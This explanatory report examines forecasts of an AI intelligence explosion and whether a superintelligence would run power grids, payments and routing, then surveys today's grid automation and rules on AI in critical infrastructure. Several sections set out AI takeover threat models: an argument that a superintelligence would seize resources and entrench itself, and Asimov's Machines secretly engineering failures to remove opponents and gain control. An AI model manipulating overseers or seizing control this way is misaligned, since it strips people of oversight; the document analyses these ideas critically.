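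Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They define r as λ/β, the ratio of the two quantities that stand for duplicated effort and ideas getting harder to find in Jones's model. (This is not the exponent r used earlier, but 1 is again the dividing line.) Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the inputs across the areas, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine would take

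4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the same equation ran for roughly two more months, the speed would become infinite, which Chan and colleagues say real constraints make impossible. (Li and colleagues reach infinity in under 17 months with the same inputs because they take 4.5 months as the doubling time at the very start, which is already shrinking during the first doubling.)

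The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. The evidence for r is also thin. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The historical data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

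Chan and colleagues accept that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are approaching it. They extend the recent trend in METR's time horizon to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects lasting several months. They call this extrapolation tentative, and Naam would say that the time horizon measures the wrong kind of task.

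To resolve the uncertainty, they want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu needed much the same information and had to guess it from one press report.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The best-known forecast of a fast take-off is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario predicts that coding agents will set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI passing human level around the middle of that year and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario.

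The group has since changed its dates a great deal. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The dates then moved earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer, made only small changes.

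METR's report on Anthropic had a much larger effect. Thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters behind the November update now expected such a system in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply that going from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work could take less than a year.

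Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano said in November there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. Thezvi reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the present course, and that he wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones calls such short timescales an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

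Thezvi is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He thinks everyone should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline rather than one possibility. Naam is much more skeptical, and argues that data from real work contradict some forecasts, including the group's latest updates.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
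| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | Nobody acts to slow it down |
| Christiano, November | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6–12 months | No pause |

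The AI Futures Project may have gone too far when it brought its forecasts forward by three years. Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as much as it seemed to at only about 4%, so he had good reason to change his mind if the acceleration was real. But the group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on its new dates, and the measurement in that report is uncertain. The next measurement could easily lead the group to move its dates back.

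If the AI Futures Project is right, the take-off could also be fast by Christiano's 2018 definition. By late 2026, world output had not come close to growing 19% a year, the rate at which it doubles in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy soon began doubling every year, no four-year doubling would have come first. One could come first only if factories, power stations and the rest of the physical economy took several years to catch up with the software.

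## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence would run the world's infrastructure?

The claim can mean that a superintelligence would be able to run power grids, payments, transport and communications, that it would end up running them, that people should let it, or that running them is part of the definition of a superintelligence. These claims need different evidence, and the last one is false. People also mean different things by "run", from giving advice to deciding who goes without electricity in a shortage.

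### Two stories behind the claim

The idea of a machine that runs everything is older than the computer. In *The Machine Stops*, the novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined people living underground, each alone in a small room with buttons for food, clothing, music and baths, all supplied by one worldwide Machine. A Central Committee is nominally in charge, but it mostly announces changes that nobody chose, and no one "understood the monster as a whole". When the Machine starts to fail, complaints go to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Communications then break down worldwide, a central power station in France fails, and people die in the dark.

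In Forster's story, people come to depend on the Machine, infrastructure that none of them can repair. They therefore lose control of it without anyone or anything taking it from them, and the Machine never shows any intelligence.

Asimov (1950) came closer to the modern claim in *I, Robot*. In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", four giant computers called Machines each handle the economy of one region of the Earth. They work out what factories should make, where to build them and how much labour a project needs. Engineers developed the Machines in about ten steps, using each artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, and humans can no longer check the result.

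Officially the Machines only give advice, with no way to "enforce obedience". The world's chief administrator investigates small failures, such as surplus steel and a canal two months behind schedule. He suspects that opponents are ignoring the advice to discredit the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that a Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and can allow for it next time. For example, if a manager always builds a tenth less than the Machine recommends, it can get about 100 units by recommending 111. She concludes that the Machines are instead causing the small failures on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs. By the end she credits them with "absolute control of our economy".

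As the story shows, the right to refuse advice means little if the adviser can predict who will refuse. But Asimov simplifies the problem by having his characters agree that the Machines can't be wrong and care only about humanity. The administrator also denies that the Machines are "super-brains". They specialize in economic data, so even in this story, controlling the economy doesn't require general superintelligence.

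### Could it, and would it?

Popular accounts mostly describe what a superintelligence would be able to do. An online glossary entry, *Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)*, includes the prediction that such a system could "manage global systems perfectly". *Artificial Super Intelligence*, a page on the computer maker Lenovo's website, lists autonomous decisions in financial markets, supply chains and urban planning among the most promising uses. Neither explains how the machine would come to make those decisions.

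In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful AI that has no body but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and that could run as millions of copies. Such a system could in principle operate any equipment that accepts commands from a computer. Somebody would still have to connect it and give it permission, or fail to keep it out.

Some forecasts give superintelligence control of more than infrastructure. Rodriguez, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems "will effectively control everything", including robot armies and the information people see. This control is part of a future that Kokotajlo considers good, in which democratic processes decide what values the systems have. He puts the odds of that future at roughly 25–30%.

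An economist's essay of January 2026 about life with a superintelligence sets out the usual argument for expecting a takeover. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. A superintelligence would therefore seek control whatever it ultimately wanted, and sooner or later it would go after things it needed, such as electricity and minerals. Software copies itself almost instantly and most data centres are on the internet, so the first such system could entrench itself before it had a rival. The economist expects people to lose control once AI crosses any one of three thresholds:

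- It becomes better than people at making and carrying out plans.
- It replaces human thinking instead of adding to it.
- It improves itself without human help.

The economist sees no concrete path to a machine that takes over and then looks after people well.

Even if this argument is right about motives, it shows only that a superintelligence would want electricity, not that it would want to run a grid. A machine that diverted every power station to its own data centres would control the infrastructure but would no longer run it for anyone else. The thresholds also seem too strict. An AI could replace most office workers and still do as its owners told it.

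Some critics object to treating any of this as a forecast. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He argues that people who accept advanced AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. His objection is even stronger for infrastructure, because unless a machine breaks into a power grid, it can control the grid only if the people responsible for it allow that.

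The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suggests that intelligence far above the human level might favour cooperation over domination, though even a kind machine might still end up running everything. His evidence is thin. He finds that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, but he adds that he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence.

### Should it?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that people should probably try to put a machine in charge for a while. His reasoning has five premises:

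1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor it and head off disasters.
4. A limited guardian is much easier to build than a machine that could safely bring about a full singularity.
5. Permanent or very long-lasting limits on new technology are undesirable.

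The guardian, which Goertzel calls an "AI Nanny", would have access to worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots, and links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. He doesn't name power grids or payments, though his list ends with "and so on and so forth". The AI's goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and helping to end shortages of food, water and housing. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. He calls the machine "mildly superhuman", though he suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes.

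He accepts that the plan would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the machine without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, connects the idea to Chalmers's argument that an intelligence explosion might fail because people choose not to continue. People could build a nanny to delay the singularity or prevent it forever.

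Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a friendly superintelligence, according to the reference entry *Nanny AI*. Their objection seems largely right. Goertzel forbids his machine to change itself much, which avoids the hard problem of keeping its goals stable through repeated self-improvement. But its programmers would still have to tell it what most people would oppose if they knew more, and they couldn't be sure that it understood this as they did. Goertzel concedes that the problem has no perfect solution and argues that the alternatives are worse.

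### Ability doesn't confer authority

No standard definition of superintelligence includes running infrastructure. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* defines it by "intellectual powers beyond those of humans", and the definitions from Good's to Genewein and colleagues' also concern only how well a machine thinks. Being the best electrical engineer in a country doesn't entitle someone to walk into a control room and start opening switches. Similarly, a machine could meet all these definitions on an isolated computer whose owners only asked it about mathematics.

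A superintelligent machine might soon talk or hack its way out of confinement, but predicting that it would requires assumptions about its motives, its powers of persuasion and other people's security, and any of these could be wrong. The historian Michael Bess (2020) separates such questions in *Plan B for Strong AI*. He asks whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether people will build one, whether a single global power will then emerge, and whether that power will be benevolent.

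### Bostrom's singleton and sovereign

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" a singleton. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

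Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which may be impossible to solve while many independent powers compete. But a bad singleton could ruin the whole of civilisation. A badly run country can lose people to its neighbours, copy them or fall behind them, whereas a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

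Being a singleton is different from running infrastructure. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. It could leave existing operators in charge of every power station. A machine could also operate every power station on Earth without being a singleton, if governments could still replace it.

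In his 2014 book, Bostrom used "sovereign" for a different idea, an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-term goals. He contrasted it with an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next. If a power line were damaged, an oracle would explain how to repair it when asked, and a genie would repair it when told to. A sovereign told to keep the city supplied with power would decide for itself whether to repair the line. Several sovereigns could exist at once, but a world can have at most one singleton by definition.

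### Five levels of management

How much a machine "runs" depends on which decisions it makes. Suppose a city can get at most 2,000 megawatts from its power stations and lines, and a heatwave pushes demand to 2,100. The table shows what a machine might do about the 100-megawatt shortfall at each level of management.

| Level | When | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Any time | Warns of the shortage and suggests asking factories to use less, but people decide |
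| Real-time control | Seconds to minutes | Draws on batteries or disconnects customers before the imbalance causes a wider blackout |
| Scheduling | Hours to weeks ahead | Postpones maintenance at a 150-megawatt plant so that it can run that evening |
| Investment planning | Years ahead | Chooses whether to build a large battery or another line, and where |
| Policy | Until someone changes it | Decides who loses power first, what customers pay and how rare shortages should be |

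Operational control is the authority to change the settings of a running system. It includes real-time control and any scheduling that operators have to follow. A machine could have complete operational control of the city's supply while people still chose what to build and whom to protect. Or a machine could plan the grid for the next thirty years while human operators worked the switches.

Greater intelligence helps least with policy. A machine might predict very accurately what would happen if it cut off a data centre instead of a suburb. The prediction wouldn't settle whether the suburb's residents had a stronger claim to the electricity, because that depends on whose interests should count for more. Real-time control has the much narrower aim of keeping supply and demand in balance, but it gives people very little time to object.

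Lenovo's examples are mostly about scheduling and investment planning. Goertzel's AI nanny would need power over policy, since it would decide which technologies to forbid. Asimov's Machines officially only give advice, but Calvin believes they are choosing the direction of civilisation.

### One system or many?

A thousand AI systems could together run the world's infrastructure, each working for a different utility, bank or railway and subject to courts and regulators. That would be very different from having a single machine in charge, even if people did just as little of the work.

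Counting the parties who can change the instructions is more useful than counting the models. If 500 utilities license the same model and each sets its goals, the model is under 500 separate authorities. A shared flaw could still make all the copies fail on the same day. And if the copies pursued their own goals instead of the utilities', they might act together. Bostrom allows for something like this, since he counts individuals and cultures that all share the same basic values as a single agency. Asimov's four Machines are also less separate than they look, because each relies on the others' results, so an error in one would spread to the rest.

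Goertzel's nanny has to be one system, or several that reliably act as one, because an independent rival could develop the technology the nanny was supposed to prevent. A machine singleton also requires this unity, as does the prediction that the first superintelligence will take everything. Unity isn't required for the claim that AI could run infrastructure well, or for a forecast that AI will eventually run most of it. Kokotajlo's handful of systems falls between these two groups.

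The number of systems is also partly a political choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

### What the strong version requires

In its strong version, the claim is that one superintelligence would have operational control of power grids, payments, transport and communications almost everywhere. This requires four conditions to hold at the same time. They aren't independent, because a very competent machine might earn authority through good work or get access by breaking in. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore probably make the claim look less likely than it is. But any one of them could fail while the other three held:

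- Access: the machine receives reliable measurements from the equipment and can send it commands. A valve that someone has to turn by hand is out of reach unless the machine has a robot or a person to turn it.
- Competence: it keeps these systems working at least as reliably as people do, including during rare faults, attacks and disasters for which it has few examples to learn from.
- Authority: owners, regulators and governments let its decisions stand, or can't overrule them.
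- Worldwide reach: the same machine has access, competence and authority in nearly every country, including countries that are rivals or at war.

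## How is infrastructure run today, and how much is already automatic?

Machines already make most of the second-by-second decisions in power grids, payments and internet routing. Nearly all of these machines follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, and some are little more complex than a thermostat. People mostly use machine learning for advice, and they still decide what to build and who goes without in a shortage.

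### An electricity grid, from milliseconds to years

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations and batteries have to supply it as customers use it. The American system has about 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, according to Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, cited in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Different people and machines manage the system on different timescales.

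| Timescale | Information used | Decision | Who or what decides | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Current and voltage on one line | Whether to disconnect the line | A protective relay | The line's owner |
| Seconds | Frequency at one generator | How far to open its valve | The generator's governor | The plant's owner |
| Seconds to minutes | Frequency, and flows to neighbouring areas | How much the area's plants should adjust | A control computer and a dispatcher | The area's grid operator |
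| About five minutes | Demand, prices and line limits | How much each plant produces | Software that operators supervise | The grid operator |
| A day ahead | Forecasts of demand and weather | Which plants to start | Software, with changes by operators | The grid operator, and plant owners who promised power |
| Years | Long-term forecasts, costs and objections | What to build | Utilities, investors and regulators | Company boards, regulators and governments |

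A protective relay disconnects a line when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the wire. One common type divides voltage by current. Suppose a line normally carries 500 amps at 200,000 volts, which gives 400 ohms, and the relay is set to act below 32 ohms. A short circuit halfway along the line might bring the result down to 20 ohms, and the relay would then open a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. An engineer chose the 32-ohm setting well before the fault, and the relay acts too quickly for anyone to intervene.

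The next task is to keep the frequency steady. Frequency is how many times the current alternates each second, which is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe and most of Asia. Tumino explains in *Frequency Control in a Power System* (2020) that drift can disturb customers' equipment or even make the system fail. When customers use more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

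Each large generator has a governor, which measures the generator's speed and lets in more steam or water when it slows. With a typical setting, a 5% drop in frequency would call for the generator's full output, so if the frequency falls 0.1%, from 60 to 59.94 hertz, a 500-megawatt generator adds 10 megawatts. NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, calls this primary control in its *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) and describes it as automatic and local. The generators don't need to communicate, because the frequency is the same signal for all of them.

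Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency too low. To restore it, each area's grid operator has a computer that calculates the area control error every few seconds. Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that describes how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. Suppose B is −100, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and the area is exporting 400 megawatts instead of the planned 500. The error is −100 − 20 = −120, so the computer signals the area's plants to produce 120 megawatts more. If the area were instead exporting 20 megawatts more than planned, only because its governors were responding to a shortage in a neighbouring area, its error would be zero. The formula therefore also shows which area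 caused the imbalance. According to ps-wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), the dispatcher makes further adjustments by hand.

Every five minutes or so, software calculates the cheapest way to meet demand for electricity. If customers need 1,000 megawatts and there are two 600-megawatt plants, one costing $20 per megawatt-hour and the other $50, the cheap plant runs at 600 and the expensive one at 400. But if the line from the cheap plant can carry only 500 megawatts, each plant produces 500, and the hourly cost rises from $32,000 to $35,000. A real grid has hundreds of plants and thousands of lines, but the calculation still relies on mathematics that dates from the 1940s and involves no machine learning.

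Some power plants take many hours to start, so operators have to choose a day ahead which ones will run. In much of the United States, plant owners submit offers, software picks the cheapest workable combination for each hour, and operators add more plants if they think there is too little spare capacity. New power lines and plants take years because utilities have to forecast demand, raise money, get permits and deal with local objections.

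Someone is still responsible when a machine makes the decision. A power plant's owner, for example, can't avoid a penalty by blaming the governor, the device that automatically adjusts a generator's output when the grid's frequency changes. FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, a US federal rule, requires each grid operator to provide a share of the frequency response that the wider network needs. In Texas, a standard posted by Texas RE, which enforces the rules there, requires the operator to report certain frequency disturbances within 14 days and calculate how well each generator has responded over the past year.

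Automatic equipment can also carry out a policy that people set in advance, such as which neighbourhoods lose power first. If the grid's frequency keeps falling and reaches a preset level, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers. In Texas, the first group loses power at 59.3 hertz.

### Payments and internet routing

Suppose a Polish company pays a Kenyan supplier in dollars. Its bank's software checks the balance and compares the names with sanctions lists, then sends a message to an American bank where the Polish bank has a dollar account. The American bank takes the money from that account and passes it to a bank that holds dollars for the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. Most payments like this go through without anyone looking at them. Compliance staff review the ones the software flags, and each bank answers to its own country's regulators.

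Many of the messages travel over Swift, a bank-owned cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. Swift doesn't hold or move the money. It also can't set its own policy on whom to serve. In March 2022, for example, EU law required it to disconnect seven Russian banks.

Payments are also the part of infrastructure where machine learning has been used longest to make decisions without human approval. Card companies have used neural networks to score transactions for fraud since the 1990s, and a bank's software can decline a purchase based on the score before anyone sees it. A mistake usually embarrasses the customer and leads to a phone call, which is probably why banks were willing to automate this so early.

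Internet routing is even less centralised. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, using a shared set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol. A router chooses among the available routes according to preferences set by its owner's engineers and, other things being equal, takes the path through the fewest networks. If a cable breaks, routers withdraw the old route and usually find another within seconds or minutes. Standards bodies publish the protocol and registries allocate addresses, but neither can order a network to carry anyone's traffic.

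This arrangement depends heavily on trust. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to some of its addresses. The announcement leaked abroad through another company, and routers around the world preferred it because it covered a narrower block of addresses than YouTube's own. Much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours, until engineers at several companies fixed the problem with no central operator to call. Many, but not all, networks now check cryptographic records of who may announce which addresses.

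### Nobody operates any of these worldwide

The strong version of the claim about superintelligence requires one machine to have authority over infrastructure in nearly every country. No person or organisation has that authority now, so nobody could simply hand it over.

Ownership is divided even within countries. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, some owned by investors, some by cities and some by their own customers. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, owns neither the power stations nor the lines. China is much more centralised. Its State Grid serves more than a billion people, but a separate company supplies the south of the country.

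Law and technical standards divide the grids further. The eastern and western halves of North America and most of Texas run as separate networks, joined only by special converters. Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west. Continental Europe shares one frequency from Portugal to Turkey, but national operators still balance their own areas and answer to their own regulators. Payments and routing are more connected, since a message can cross the world in a second, but the banks and networks that handle it have separate owners and fall under different governments.

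### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-documented case of machine learning moving from advice to control is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind, which Google owned, announced that its system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. If cooling took a tenth of a site's electricity, that would save 4% of the site's total. At the time, the system only recommended settings for fans and other equipment, and staff decided whether to use them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

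In 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors send a snapshot of the cooling system to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions it has low confidence in or that break safety limits, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
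4. A local control system at the data centre checks the chosen action against its own limits, then carries it out.

Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and ordinary rule-based control would take over smoothly. If the AI broke a safety limit, the equipment automatically went to a neutral state.

The energy savings from direct control rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, even though this meant smaller savings. That restriction doesn't necessarily explain the gap between 30% and 40%, because the two figures, both from the company, may have different baselines.

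Google's operators had found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether it could do this alone. Nobody had to trick or overrule them. But automatic control was less risky to try in a data centre than on a national grid, because three conditions held that don't hold for a grid. Google owned all of the equipment, temperatures changed slowly enough for a five-minute control cycle, and a failure would mainly have hurt Google.

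### What grids use AI for now

In 2025 and 2026, most of the AI that utilities described publicly gave advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, names demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first as typical uses. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. India's Tata Power uses machine learning to warn engineers of failures weeks or months ahead, and the engineers then do the maintenance. (That example comes from ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs*, which reads like marketing for this kind of software.)

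More ambitious tools for control rooms are still being tested. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that would help operators decide, for example, which power lines to shut off during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes systems that combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models can produce false information. The laboratory tests the tools in its own operations centre, and its researchers say they want to support human oversight rather than replace it.

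Planning may change sooner. Before a large data centre can connect to a grid, engineers have to study how it would affect everything nearby, which can take months or years. Hamann told a conference in July 2026 that his team's models could do such studies in minutes, and that operators examine only a handful of the billions of plausible scenarios. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and MIT are working on machine learning for the same problem. Faster studies would help people choose what to build, but they would still have to get permission and build it.

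AI controls some equipment, mostly at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes programs that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that delay running appliances until electricity is cheaper. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. RAND also reports that grid operators use AI to isolate faults, but doesn't specify whether the software opens the switches itself.

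Some industrial controllers now contain small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with US and foreign partners in December 2025. Large language models are typically used in business offices, on data copied out of the control network.

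An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is a serious obstacle to giving AI more control, because utilities have to account to a regulator for every major disturbance. Utility Dive reports that New York's auditors have also warned about utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, so AI can cause concern even when it only gives advice.

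Divided ownership creates another problem, because operators won't all adopt AI at the same time. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid and found that its performance began to decline as more operators had AI. Those without it struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Real grids will probably also go through a period when only some operators have AI.

### The rules on AI in critical infrastructure

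The European Union's AI Act allows AI to control infrastructure but puts some of these systems in a high-risk category. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions that a system has to meet to fall into the infrastructure part of this category:

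- Its developer intends it as a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is one that a government has formally designated as critical.

The high-risk list leaves out payments and most of the advisory tools that utilities use. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the European Commission, classes software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that forecasts electricity demand. It also excludes a system that predicts imbalances on the grid because the link to harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect stability and interrupt supply.

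Some of the distinctions look hard to apply. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as stability, but not if it only enriches the decisions of a human operator who checks the results. A utility could plausibly describe the same program either way.

The duties for this category were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude tools used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience where safety isn't involved. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a program that ran a power station would probably qualify even if its aim was to save fuel. The Commission's consultation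 on its draft guidelines closed before the amendments took effect, so some of the examples in the guidelines may change.

McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives private utilities some reason to install AI early and then leave it alone, even though the software needs regular updates.

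CISA's guidance isn't binding, but it is more direct about control. It advises operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation
- send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network
- make sure that staff keep the skills to run the equipment without AI.

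CISA and its partners think language models "almost certainly" shouldn't make safety decisions, and they hold humans ultimately responsible for safety.

How people can control an automatic system depends on how fast it acts. Nobody can approve a relay's action in a tenth of a second, so people have to control it through limits they set beforehand. CISA allows for this by recommending safety thresholds where AI changes the control logic. Google's cooling system had such limits in 2018, along with a manual override and a fallback, but it acted without waiting for approval.

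### Which of the five levels are already automatic?

For a typical large grid in late 2026, the five levels of management looked roughly like this.

| Level | Who does it now | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | People, with a lot of help from software | Common, especially for forecasts and maintenance |
| Real-time control | Automatic, with operators handling exceptions | Limited, mostly in local controllers and customers' equipment |
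| Scheduling | Software proposes and people can change the result | Forecasts that feed into the schedule |
| Investment planning | People, using computer models | Early projects to speed up studies |
| Policy | People | Little or none in making the decision |

Payments and routing follow much the same pattern. Real-time control is automatic in both, and machine learning makes decisions mainly about card fraud. Banks and network companies choose their own investments, while governments decide on sanctions and regulation.

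Automation has gone furthest where the goal is narrow and there is no time to consult a person. Policy, where people disagree about the goal, is hardly automated at all. Software already does the calculations for scheduling and planning, and people mainly check them, so a more intelligent machine could take over much of this work without anyone having to rethink what a grid is for. If approving its proposals became tedious, operators might ask to skip that step, as Google's operators did.

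## Would greater intelligence be enough to run it well?

Greater intelligence would probably let a machine run much of the world's infrastructure better than people do, but it wouldn't be enough to run it perfectly. Signals take time to travel, some calculations are too large for any computer, and people keep useful information to themselves. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, and a single controller could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

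Human operators face most of these limits too, so the limits don't show that a machine would do worse than people. They count mainly against the claim that a superintelligence would manage global systems perfectly, and against having one machine make every decision.

### Distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 100 milliseconds to cross 20,000 kilometres. If a tree falls on a power line in New Zealand and the controller is in Spain, on the other side of the world, the controller's reply arrives about 200 milliseconds later, even if it computes it instantly. That is ten cycles of a 50-hertz grid, and a relay would normally have disconnected the line by then.

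The machine could get round this by choosing the relays' settings in advance, or by running copies of itself close to the equipment. A signal covers 1,000 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, so a regional copy could at least receive a measurement and respond within one cycle. But distant copies couldn't consult each other in time. If a power station failed and two copies each made up the whole loss, the surplus would be as large as the original shortage. Generators' governors avoid this because engineers set each generator's share of the response beforehand. A superintelligence might design a better rule for sharing the work, but in the first tenth of a second its copies would mostly follow that rule.

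Distance hardly matters for slower decisions. A delay of 200 milliseconds makes no difference to a schedule that changes every five minutes.

### Computation

Engineers call the task of finding the cheapest workable settings for a grid "optimal power flow". It is hard partly because, with alternating current, the flow along a line isn't simply proportional to the quantities that operators control. Choosing which plants to switch on makes it harder, because many plants must either be off or produce at least some minimum, such as 200 megawatts. Plans with such a plant off or at 200 megawatts may both work, but the plan halfway between them, at 100, doesn't. Mathematicians call problems like this non-convex, and a program that solves them by improving its plan in small steps can get stuck on a mediocre one.

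Mathematicians have proved that optimal power flow is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A system of 100 plants that can each be on or off has 2^100 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Grid operators still solve such problems every day, because real grids are rarely as hard as the worst case. Their software first solves an easier version, for example one in which plants can be half on. This version has fewer restrictions, so its best plan can't cost more than the best real plan. If that plan costs $990,000 and the software has found a real plan for $1,000,000, the real plan costs at most about 1% more than the best one. The software can then stop without checking the remaining plans.

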